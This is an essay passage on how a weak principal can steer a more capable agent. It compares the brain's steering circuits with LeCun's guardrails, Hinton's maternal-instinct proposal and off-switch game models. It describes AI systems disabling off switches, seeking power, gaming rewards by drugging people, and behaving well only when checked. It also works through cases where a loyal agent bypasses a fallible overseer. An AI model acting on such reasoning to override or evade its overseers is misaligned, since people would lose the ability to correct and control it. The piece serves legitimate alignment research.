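He guessed that the genome might pick out a location in the cortex and make activity there rewarding, but he then rejected the idea. Some people lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood, and the functions of the missing half move to the other side, so a reward tied to a fixed location would no longer match the function that had moved.

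Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, replied in a December 2025 interview with Patel (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*) that he thinks Byrnes has an answer. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do.

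Marblestone's example is a spider. When something small and dark rushes towards a person, an innate circuit makes her flinch. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many parts of the cortex and learns which ones tend to come just before a flinch, including some that represent the idea of a spider. Later, when a friend tells her there is a spider on her back, those signals become active and the assessor predicts a flinch, even though she hasn't seen the spider. The steering subsystem can react to this prediction without having any concept of spiders, friends or speech.

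A simplified learning rule shows how this could work. Suppose an assessor's prediction runs from 0 (no flinch) to 1 (certain flinch), and after each experience it moves a fifth of the way towards what happened. If a flinch follows the idea of a spider every time, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, and reaches 0.89 after ten experiences. If a flinch follows some other idea only once in a hundred times, the prediction averages about 0.01. Real neurons may use a different rule, but any rule of this kind needs only a record of when the person flinched.

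The assessor translates events that the steering subsystem cannot interpret into signals it can act on, roughly as a king's court should do for him. The steering subsystem's own reactions keep correcting the assessor, which is a safeguard most courts lack.

Research on hunger shows this kind of correction. ASBMB's *The neurons that make us feel hangry* describes how Amber Alhadeff and colleagues fed mice an artificially sweetened gel with no calories. At first the gel briefly quieted the AgRP neurons, but each bite had less effect as the mice learned that the gel did not nourish them. Calories arriving in the gut quieted the neurons more reliably. In the simplified rule, a prediction of nourishment that started at 1 would fall to 0.11 after ten bites without calories.

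The safeguard works because the gut measures what matters and sends its signal within minutes. The body could not correct an assessor whose predictions it could never check.

### How well the evidence supports two subsystems

In the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone lists several findings that support Byrnes's account. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That would make sense if evolution had built many specialised instructions there and left the cortex fairly uniform. Researchers have also found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and others that help control mating, so at least some social behaviour depends on the steering part.

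Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. Byrnes's theory predicts something like this, because it needs many separate teaching signals as well as a general reward.

There is also evidence that steering affects how the cortex develops. Neuroscience News reported in 2022 that AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus help shape the structure and function of the prefrontal cortex in mice. This fits the claim that the hypothalamus influences the cortex, but suggests that it does more than reward what the cortex does.

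The boundary is less clear in songbirds. A young songbird memorises an adult's song and practises until its own song matches. Its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory, and the error signals weaken when it sings to a mate. Marblestone takes this as evidence for Thought Assessors, since the reward depends on a learned comparison. But this also means that learned content helps to set the reward, so the steering part is not simply fixed and separate from the part it trains.

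It is also uncertain how much of the cortex starts from scratch. Brain scans of infants a few months old already show areas that respond more to faces than to other things. Rapid learning could explain this, especially if the brainstem directs babies' attention to faces, but so could some innate organisation of the cortex.

Even for the hunger circuit, one of the best studied, the usual description was incomplete. It included two groups of neurons, one promoting hunger and the other fullness. Rockefeller University's *Newly discovered neurons change our understanding of how the brain handles hunger* reports a third type that quickly counteracts the urge to eat.

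Marblestone calls the theory far from validated in its details, and told Patel it was very speculative. There is strong evidence that small innate circuits can drive particular behaviours, including social ones, but much weaker evidence for Thought Assessors, the part of the theory that would explain how a weak principal can steer by ideas it does not have.

### Where the steering goes wrong

Contraception is the usual example of a learner departing from its original purpose. For most of human history, a desire for sex was enough to produce children, but people then worked out how to satisfy it without having any. Musk told Fridman that a "stupendous amount of thinking" had gone into sex without procreation. By United Nations estimates, more than half of all countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration.

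The mice soon learned that the gel had no calories, but the body has no comparable test for descendants. A reward for having grandchildren would come decades too late to reinforce the behavior that led to them. Evolution therefore produced earlier rewards that used to correlate with having descendants, much like the proxies in Christiano's scenario. The failure is only partial, because many people also want children and love the ones they have.

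In dieting, the steering subsystem usually wins. Most people who lose weight by dieting later regain much of it. The Jackson Laboratory describes an experiment in which AgRP neurons in hungry mice became less active when the mice saw food, before they had eaten any. A wooden pellet that looked like food caused a slight drop in activity, which quickly reversed when the mice discovered what it was. The researchers took this as evidence that the neurons send an unpleasant signal that eating relieves. If people are similar, a dieter has to put up with a recurring discomfort as well as turn down a pleasure.

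Addictive drugs act on the reward system more directly, as the electrodes did in Olds and Milner's rats. Users can still plan, and may be very resourceful in getting the drug. But most people who know that cocaine would feel good do not seek it out. Past rewards have taught them to care about other things, such as their work and families, and they have never had the reward that would train them to want cocaine. This suggests that a learner able to take control of its own reward signal will not necessarily do so, though if it does, the reward may train it to continue.

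Appetite-suppressing drugs are a different case because people use them to deliberately change what the steering subsystem receives. Semaglutide imitates a gut hormone that acts on the brainstem and hypothalamus. In a trial published by John Wilding and colleagues in 2021, adults who took it for 68 weeks and received lifestyle advice lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their body weight, compared with 2.4 per cent for those who took a placebo. In a follow-up, participants had regained about two-thirds of the lost weight a year after stopping.

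Dieters fought hunger by willpower for centuries, with little success. The steering subsystem seemed secure partly because nobody knew how to act on it directly. Researchers eventually understood the signal that regulates hunger well enough to imitate it with a drug. The subsystem has no defence against this, because it responds to the drug as it would to a meal.

### Three possible principals

Whether these cases count as failures depends on who the principal is. It could be evolution, the steering subsystem or the whole person, and an outcome that serves one often doesn't serve the others.

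| Case | Evolution (descendants) | Steering subsystem (its own signals) | The person (considered wishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Loses | Mostly satisfied | Usually gains |
| A diet that fails | Little effect | Prevails | Loses |
| Addiction | Usually loses | Receives a false signal | Usually loses |
| Appetite-suppressing drugs | Little effect | Receives a false signal | Usually gains |

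Evolution has no wishes, but if we treat leaving descendants as its goal and ask the three questions used for other principals, it is a very weak principal. It can convey the goal only through proxies, and it can respond to a person's actions only through how many descendants that person leaves. Its corrections take generations. For example, if a strong wish for children is partly hereditary, it may become more common now that contraception exists, but technology will probably have changed many times before it does.

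The steering subsystem does much better on the same questions. Its signals are specific, it has its own sensors, and it can make an animal uncomfortable until the animal responds. But it steers only towards the state its circuits detect. In the case of hunger, it has real authority over the learner but no way to detect that the food is bad for the person eating it.

The person most closely matches a human who wants an AI to do something, because only the person has considered wishes about the future. Those wishes depend on both subsystems, so the person is not a third part of the brain that commands the other two.

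An AI's developers are closer to evolution's position. They choose a reward function, the rule that scores the system's behaviour, and training then shapes the system around it. The reward function corresponds to the steering subsystem. Patel's example therefore supports the claim that a simple reward function can have a lasting influence on a very capable system. It does not show that the system will pursue what its developers intended, since contraception lets the reward keep its influence without serving its original purpose. Developers have a great advantage over evolution, though, because they can look ahead and change the reward before it causes harm.

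### What people have over an AI

The brainstem's influence depends partly on its position inside the same body as the cortex, where its signals help shape plans as they form. A person who reads an AI's finished proposal has no such position. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, want to recreate the brainstem's position by building fixed drives into machines. Unlike the brainstem, developers can also read and change every number in the learner, which would be a decisive advantage if they understood what the numbers meant.

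Developers control the reward signal during training, but users of the finished system mostly do not. Asterisk pointed out that current AI systems did not learn continuously, so a user could complain about a bad answer without changing how the system would tend to respond next time. The brainstem, by contrast, keeps rewarding and punishing throughout life. Even developers could lose control of the reward signal if a system learned to interfere with its own scoring, as people have learned to interfere with hunger.

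The timing of steering also differs. An infant's cortex can do almost nothing when steering begins, so it cannot yet work around the signals that shape it. Companies usually train a language model on an enormous amount of text before rewarding it for behaving as they want, and by then it already contains a good deal of information about people, including how to deceive them. One benefit of this order is that the model already has a concept of honesty, whereas the steering subsystem has to reach the corresponding concept in the cortex indirectly. Marblestone adds that if such language models keep improving until they reach general intelligence, Byrnes's account of the brain may be of little use in making them safe.

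Even a programmer with full control of the reward would still have to decide what to reward. Byrnes says a programmer might give a machine, among other drives, a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but he adds that no one knows how to build it. He does not expect kindness to appear on its own as a system becomes more intelligent, and he cites high-functioning sociopaths, who understand other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts.

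People would also need something like the gut's calorie sensor, a way to check results without relying on the AI's account of them. For some tasks this is easy, because people can see whether a bridge carries its load or read a bank balance. But the results of a long research project or a plan for an entire economy may come too late, or people may be unable to tell that they are bad. People could train a second system to predict their own judgments, much as a Thought Assessor predicts a flinch, but it would learn only from cases they could judge.

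Finally, the cortex cannot live apart from the brainstem. The brainstem keeps the heart and lungs working, and if it dies, the cortex dies within minutes. Both also pass on their genes through the same children. An AI, by contrast, can run on machines in another country, and it keeps working after the person it serves dies.

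## Fixed drives for machines: LeCun's design and Hinton's mother and baby

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Both have proposed deciding in advance what very capable machines will want, so that the machines stay on people's side. LeCun would build fixed drives into the machine, much as the brainstem supplies drives to the cortex. Hinton would make the machine care for people as a mother cares for her baby.

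### How LeCun's machine would choose

LeCun set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and now calls it objective-driven AI. Meta AI, his employer at the time, described its parts in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, and a cost module gives each prediction a single number for the machine's "discomfort". The actor, or planner, searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. The machine carries out the first action, observes the world again and makes a new plan.

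The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and scores immediate discomfort, such as damage or a broken rule. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Without a critic, a robot with a half-empty battery might set off on a long errand because nothing is wrong yet. A critic that has learned how such errands end would predict a high cost for the plan.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, adds guardrails. These are fixed cost terms, separate from the task, and the planner counts them at every predicted step as well as at the end. Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife past someone, and its engineers have chosen these costs:

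| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the arm straight across | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Wait until the person has moved | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot waits. But a fixed guardrail works only against harm that the machine foresees. If the robot's world model fails to predict that the person will step forward, the first plan has no guardrail cost and a total of 2, so the robot swings the knife.

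LeCun gave examples of guardrails on LinkedIn in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, they included subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not running people over. All of them would enter the design as cost terms, but some are much harder to write than others. To write the rule about running people over, engineers need to detect people and predict where the machine will go. For subservience, they need to decide which people count and find a number that rises whenever a plan departs from what those people want, including plans nobody has imagined.

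LeCun prefers this design to language models partly because he thinks nobody can make them reliably safe. In his lecture, he argues that if each word fragment has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* fragments stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 fragments would be correct only 37 per cent of the time. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and many systems now check and revise their work. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) makes the better argument that developers can train a model on common questions but can never cover all the unusual ones.

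### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how a brain-like AI would work and thinks LeCun's design might lead to a controllable AI. But in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost.

He begins with the drives LeCun's paper suggests, including hunger, pain and curiosity. If the machine is driven to avoid a low battery, it has a reason to stop people from withholding electricity. It might charm them into recharging it, or find a power supply it can use without anyone's permission. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to seek control over its situation.

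Removing those three drives would not be enough. The machine may need curiosity to learn, and even the goal of designing better solar cells gives it a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Treating it kindly would not be enough either, because kindness does not make sociopaths kind in return, even though they too feel hunger and pain.

The paper does suggest some social drives, such as finding human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. It does not explain how to build them, so Byrnes tries to work out a method. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network would learn to predict the combined score, and engineers would then freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost.

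Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it endlessly. The frozen network might score this as high as possible for company, joy and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes argues only that the design offers no strong reason to expect anything better, not that the machine would necessarily do this.

The final step concerns generalisation, meaning how a trained network behaves in cases unlike those it learned from. The frozen network has to score scenes that no human labelled, and the critic has to score plans that the machine has never tried. Planning makes both problems worse because the planner searches for the plan with the lowest cost. If the critic mistakenly gives a terrible plan a very low cost, the planner will favour it.

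A more capable planner can compare more plans, which makes it more likely to find the critic's mistakes even if the critic is equally accurate. Suppose the critic makes such a mistake about one plan in 10,000, and always rates that plan above any sound one. A planner that compares ten randomly chosen plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a bad one. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with 100,000 the planner is almost certain to pick one.

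Byrnes quotes some passages that raise another problem. LeCun writes that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, but he also lets a module called the configurator adjust the cost for different situations. In 2022 Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator as an open question. If the configurator could learn to weaken a guardrail, preventing anyone from rewriting that guardrail would offer much less protection.

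### Replies to Byrnes

One reader replied that the intrinsic cost would score the world model's internal representations rather than raw video, and that these might already distinguish a happy person from a drugged one. Byrnes agreed that this could reduce the first generalisation problem, but not the critic's. Scoring would also be harder for people, who would have to understand how the machine was representing a scene. Those representations keep changing as the machine learns, while the network that scores them stays fixed.

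Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the representations into ordinary language, and letting the world model change so slowly that people could keep up. This would help a weak principal see what the agent was planning. It would also reduce the machine's ability to learn, and a competitor might not accept the same limit.

The best reason for optimism is that human brains already contain drives towards kindness. Byrnes guesses that the brain's whole equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), but nobody knows what those lines are. He also warns that the drives may work only in someone who grows up with a human body among other people.

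Byrnes makes a strong case that the 2022 paper leaves the most important part of the design unspecified. His case that the result would be dangerous is weaker, because it depends partly on his guess about how LeCun would build it. The many simple rules LeCun listed in 2025 might prevent much ordinary harm, but they leave open how to write a cost function for empathy or subservience.

### LeCun's position in 2026

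LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start the company AMI Labs. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion to build systems that predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly. He told an audience in June that such systems might eventually reach human intelligence, but not next year. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports that in September he again rejected warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence and said language models would not lead to human-like intelligence.

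LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he told Manyika that "we will still be their boss" because people will choose what the machines work on. He compares this to a professor supervising doctoral students, some of whom are cleverer. But a professor can usually follow a student's thesis, and people may not be able to follow the machines' work. Choosing the topic gives people only formal authority, and whether they also have real authority depends on the guardrails.

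Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about OpenAI agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face in July. LeCun replied that the agents had done exactly what people asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the attack. But if the agents did what people asked, those people asked for something they didn't want, and they could make the same mistake when writing a fixed objective.

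### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton is much more worried. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any capable AI agent would soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control. He thought people would fail if they tried to dominate such a system. He said the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*).

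It is doubtful that Hinton's mother and baby are the only example of something less capable controlling something more capable, since the brainstem's influence over the cortex is arguably another. LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, since he wants to hardwire guardrails into AI much as evolution hardwired parental instincts.

Hinton also explained why the instinct might last in an AI that could rewrite itself. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop caring, because she does not want the child to come to harm. A caring AI would keep its instinct for the same reason. The argument is plausible, but it also implies that an AI would keep an instinct that developers got slightly wrong, such as caring only about hearing people laugh.

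BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports that Hinton told a 2026 conference in Toronto that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves, and that only caring systems could protect people from rogue ones. He returned to the idea that October at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts his proposed mother with an obedient assistant. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) adds that he wanted the systems to keep caring about people even if they could change their own programming.

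Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes Hinton's reason for preferring a mother to an assistant: "you can't fire your mother". This is a strange recommendation for anyone who wants to stay in control, because they would give up the power to dismiss the agent.

### Control through crying, and care without control

Hinton's comparison combines two ideas. One is that a baby controls its mother through signals she is disposed to heed, and the other is that she looks after it whether or not it controls her. Control and care often go together, as when a baby cries from hunger and its mother feeds it, but either can occur without the other.

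| Case | Does the caregiver stop the crying? | Does the baby benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| A mother feeds her hungry baby | Yes | Yes |
| A mother holds her crying baby still for a vaccination | Not at first | Yes |
| A nurse quiets a baby with opium | Yes | No |
| A parent ignores a hungry baby | No | No |

The nurse example has a historical precedent. In the nineteenth century, many caregivers gave babies soothing syrups that contained opium or morphine, and some of the babies died. As in Byrnes's heroin example, the adult removed the sign of distress but harmed the person showing it.

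A baby also has very narrow control. It can signal that something is wrong, tell when its hunger has stopped, and keep crying if nothing changes. But it cannot choose between two doctors, find out what is in the syrup, or replace its mother. Its safety therefore depends mostly on her care, which depends on her goals and judgment. A person whose AI cared for them as a mother does might live very well without having real authority over it. Whether such an AI should obey a principal who is mistaken is a separate problem.

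### What babies' signals do

Research supports the claim that babies strongly influence adults. Marc Bornstein and colleagues (2017) observed 684 mothers in 11 countries and found that they typically responded to crying by picking the baby up and talking to it. Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) altered photographs to give babies rounder faces and bigger eyes, and students found these babies cuter and felt more inclined to look after them.

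In mice, researchers have traced part of the response to the hypothalamus. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. When Zheng Wu and colleagues (2014) activated a small group of neurons there in such males, the mice stopped attacking the pups and groomed them. Destroying these neurons impaired parental care in both sexes. This is encouraging for LeCun and Hinton because it suggests that a fairly simple mechanism can turn on caring behaviour. But the mice already had the circuits for recognising and grooming a pup, and engineers would have to build the equivalent.

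Outsiders can also exploit a caregiver's response to signals. Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble (1998) showed that a cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to bring it enough food by calling like a whole brood. An AI that responded to human distress would need a way to recognise when distress was faked, including by another AI.

### How often care fails

Crying does not always bring help. In a Dutch survey by Sijmen Reijneveld and colleagues (2004), 5.6 per cent of parents of six-month-olds said they had smothered, slapped or shaken their baby at least once because of its crying. In 2022, US child protection agencies identified about 22 victims of abuse or neglect for every 1,000 children under one, and such counts don't include unreported cases.

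Care also depends on circumstances. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy describes how a mother's commitment to her newborn varies with how much help she has and how likely the child is to survive. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, parents left many thousands of babies at foundling homes, where a large share died.

Most parents care for their children, and these figures do not predict how often a machine would fail, but they are evidence against treating maternal care as automatic. The consequences of failure could also be much worse with AI. When one mother fails, relatives or neighbours may step in and other families are unaffected, but copies of an AI system could all fail together. Hinton's hope that caring systems would protect people from rogue ones therefore depends on the caring systems not having the same faults.

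### Shared genes and shared history

Parents care for their offspring because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but parents' interests still differ from their children's. In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), the biologist Robert Trivers traced this difference to the share of genes that relatives have in common. A mother is equally related to all her children, so natural selection favours giving one child more only if the benefit to that child, *B*, exceeds the harm to its future siblings, *C*. The child shares only half its genes with a full sibling, so selection favours a child that demands more whenever *B* exceeds *C*/2.

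Suppose another month of breastfeeding benefits the child by 6 units and harms its future siblings by 10. The mother should stop, since 6 is less than 10, but the child should protest, since it counts the harm to its siblings at half, and 6 is more than 5. The mother's care therefore has a limit even in the relationship Hinton chose as his model. A machine that cared more about people than about itself, as he recommends, would have to care more than the mother does.

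People and AI systems share no genes, and they have no long history in which the systems survived only if people did. People do adopt unrelated children and, as LeCun notes, often nurture helpless animals of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat, but this care extends a disposition that evolved for their own young. Developers would have to create that disposition in a machine, probably by rewarding behaviour that looked caring, and might produce a machine that behaves well only when people can check.

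### The critics, and the missing method

Boran objects that Hinton's comparison is sexist, because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female and ignores who builds AI and whom they are paid to serve. She prefers governance and accountability. Hinton could answer part of this objection by speaking of parents instead of mothers. But her question about whom developers serve would remain, because a company could build a machine that cared mainly about its customers.

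Boran also reports objections from two other critics, the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Thagard argues that maternal care depends on a physiology that computers lack, so a machine could only simulate it, and might stop when its incentives changed. A machine might not need feelings to behave reliably, but Thagard is right that caring behaviour today does not guarantee caring behaviour later. Li wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection would stand even if Hinton's plan worked, since adults may not want to be looked after like babies.

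Hinton admitted at the 2025 conference that he did not know how to implement the proposal, according to *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026), a press release from the company Zenodelic.ai. BetaKit reported that he called it "the best I can do here, so far" in Toronto.

The company claims it can do this by giving a language model a map of its "self" and attaching human welfare and user safety to it at the highest strength, 10, so that they would outweigh even the model's own survival. In April 2026 the company was still looking for a partner to test this on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Even if the weighting worked as intended, the model would need a correct idea of what human welfare is.

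## Loyal agents whose principals err: the off switch, the chess partner and the ants

Suppose developers solved the problem that LeCun and Hinton left open by building an agent that wanted only what its principal wanted. It would have no reason to extract rent from her or plot against her. But if it knew that she makes mistakes, it would sometimes have to choose between doing what she says and doing what is good for her.

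### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this choice for a robot that a human can switch off. They examined an argument that co-author Stuart Russell sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Like Byrnes's machine for designing solar cells, a robot that is sure of its goal has a reason to stay switched on, and so to disable its off switch.

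In the game, the robot is considering a single action and has three options. It can act without giving the human a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot wants the best result for her but is unsure whether this action would achieve it. She knows whether it would, although she could not write down everything she wants in advance.

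If the human always decides correctly, the robot can never do better by acting without her. She lets it proceed only when the action is good for her and switches it off only when the action is bad, so a loyal robot loses nothing by stopping. Waiting for her decision is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. This is a version of a well-known theorem that free information cannot make a rational decision worse on average.

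Suppose the action has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 0.3 chance of being worth minus 10. Acting immediately is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If she judges perfectly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The off switch is therefore worth 3 to a robot that cares only about her.

The argument depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about what she wants. A robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because lightning interrupts good and bad actions alike. A human who decided by tossing a coin would be no more useful than lightning, and waiting for her would be worth only 2. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an agent that regards its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference. Such an agent treats its owner's intervention much as it would treat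 lightning, and still has Russell's reason to disable the switch.

### How good the judge has to be

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates the value of deferring to a human who sometimes chooses wrongly. If she errs at the same rate, *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 3*e*, or 7 − 10*e*. This is more than 4, the value of acting without deferring, only when *e* is below 0.3, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. The robot should therefore defer only to a human who errs less often than it does.

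An agent that becomes more capable therefore has less reason to listen to a weak principal. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the limit on her error rate falls to 0.05. Above that limit, the robot serves her better by ignoring her, even though it is as loyal as before. In experiments, people judging difficult AI work often exceed this error rate.

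A large possible loss changes the answer. Suppose the robot is 99.5 per cent sure of success, but failure would mean a loss of 1,000 instead of 10.

| Chance of success | Loss from failure | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 95% | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.5% | 10 | 9.9 | 9.95 | 0.5% |
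| 99.5% | 1,000 | 4.95 | 9.95 | 33% |

The robot is equally confident in the last two rows, but the larger loss raises the limit from 0.5 per cent to 33 per cent. Whenever acting is better than doing nothing, the limit is *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the chance of success times the gain and *L* is the chance of failure times the loss. So even a very confident agent should consult a mediocre judge about anything that could go disastrously wrong.

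But this assumes that the judge is as good at recognising disasters as successes. If she misses every disaster and approves every good action, deferring to her is worth 4.95, the same as acting without her. If she still misses every disaster and also stops one good action in ten out of nervousness, deferring is worth about 3.96, so a loyal agent would bypass her. If she stops one good action in ten but catches half of the disasters, deferring is worth about 6.46. Her value to the agent depends mostly on whether she can recognise the rare disaster.

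Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which the human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), and a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, she chooses wrongly 12 per cent of the time when the action is worth 10 or minus 10, and practically never when it is worth minus 1,000. The model describes someone choosing a restaurant reasonably well, since she is unlikely to pick one she hates, but it fits a weak principal poorly because her worst mistakes may concern dangers she cannot see.

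They recognize that some people should not have an off switch. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool without an adult, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red button, because the child could not tell what was wrong even if the car were driving badly. They add that the argument is about the capacity to reason, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

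Developers could try to make an agent defer by lowering its confidence in its own judgment, but this would make it less useful. Suppose the agent would be right 95 per cent of the time, but its developers have set its own estimate at 70 per cent. It will then defer to a judge who errs 20 per cent of the time. Deferring is really worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, whereas acting would have been worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from, so a company selling highly versatile agents would have a commercial reason to make them more confident.

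"The Off-Switch Game" also mentions a limit of its result. In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by letting her decide. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself. An AI system that can read its owner's letters and watch her for years has many such sources.

### When obedience is insurance

The human in the off-switch game can only approve or stop what the robot proposes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead lets her give a series of orders, from which the robot can learn how much she values features of each action, such as speed or comfort. If her orders are sometimes mistaken, a robot that works out her preferences and acts on them does better on average than one that always obeys.

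The reason is that an obedient robot copies her mistakes. In the long run, the robot gains more from disobeying a human who errs more often. But her orders are also harder to learn from, so the gain takes longer to appear. A robot that learned her preferences exactly would follow an order only when it was the best one she could have given.

This result assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which the human cared about ten features and the robot's model included too few or too many. A robot whose model had extra features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model lacked some features obeyed too little, and could do worse than if it had followed orders.

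For example, a driver might tell her car to take a slower road because it is quieter and her baby is asleep. If the car's model includes time and fuel but not noise, the order looks like a mistake, and the car takes the motorway. The more orders like this she gives, the more firmly the car may conclude that she is bad at choosing roads.

In such cases deference protects against the agent being wrong about what its principal wants. Suppose the 95 per cent confident robot has a 10 per cent chance of having a bad model, in which case it is right only half the time. Its overall chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5 per cent, so the highest error rate it should accept from a judge rises from 5 to 9.5 per cent. This is still a demanding standard, but the driver is more reliable than her general error rate suggests, because she knows about the sleeping baby. People are probably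 most useful to a capable agent when its mistake concerns their own wishes, and least useful when it concerns chemistry or computer code.

The robot's confidence comes from the same model that may be faulty, so it may not know that it needs the insurance. Milli and colleagues suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own judgment, and checks whether each would make sense under some set of preferences that its model allows. If too many would not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features without harming the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

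### When the agent can see more

Unlike the human in the original game, a weak principal usually doesn't know everything relevant about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the human and the AI different information and found that a loyal AI may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and minus 1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and minus 5 on the old one, which it crashes. Not running the code is worth 0.

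If the AI always asks, the user should refuse on the old system, where the code is worth minus 1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth 2. Their average gain is then 1. They do better if the AI asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, which gains 1 on average. The user can then take a request as a sign that the code is new and agree only if she has the new system, so new code gains 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, so the best loyal AI acts without asking her half the time.

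Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. If she knows everything it knows, it can always defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can, counterintuitively, lead the AI to defer less, and so can letting the two communicate a little. Letting the AI pass on everything it has seen is safer. In the example, if it could tell the user which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and raise the average to 2. This works only if the principal can understand what the agent tells her.

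Even an agent that expects a disaster may fail to get its principal to act. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator on the floor has no training in robotics and can't read the sensors. She puts the chance that the shelf is unsafe at 30 per cent.

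For her, the action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and minus 840 if it isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. This is positive, so she would let the robot continue if it asked. Asking would waste time worth 100, and the robot expects her to say yes, so it does not ask and the stack falls. She would have intervened only if she had put the chance of an unsound shelf above about 34 per cent.

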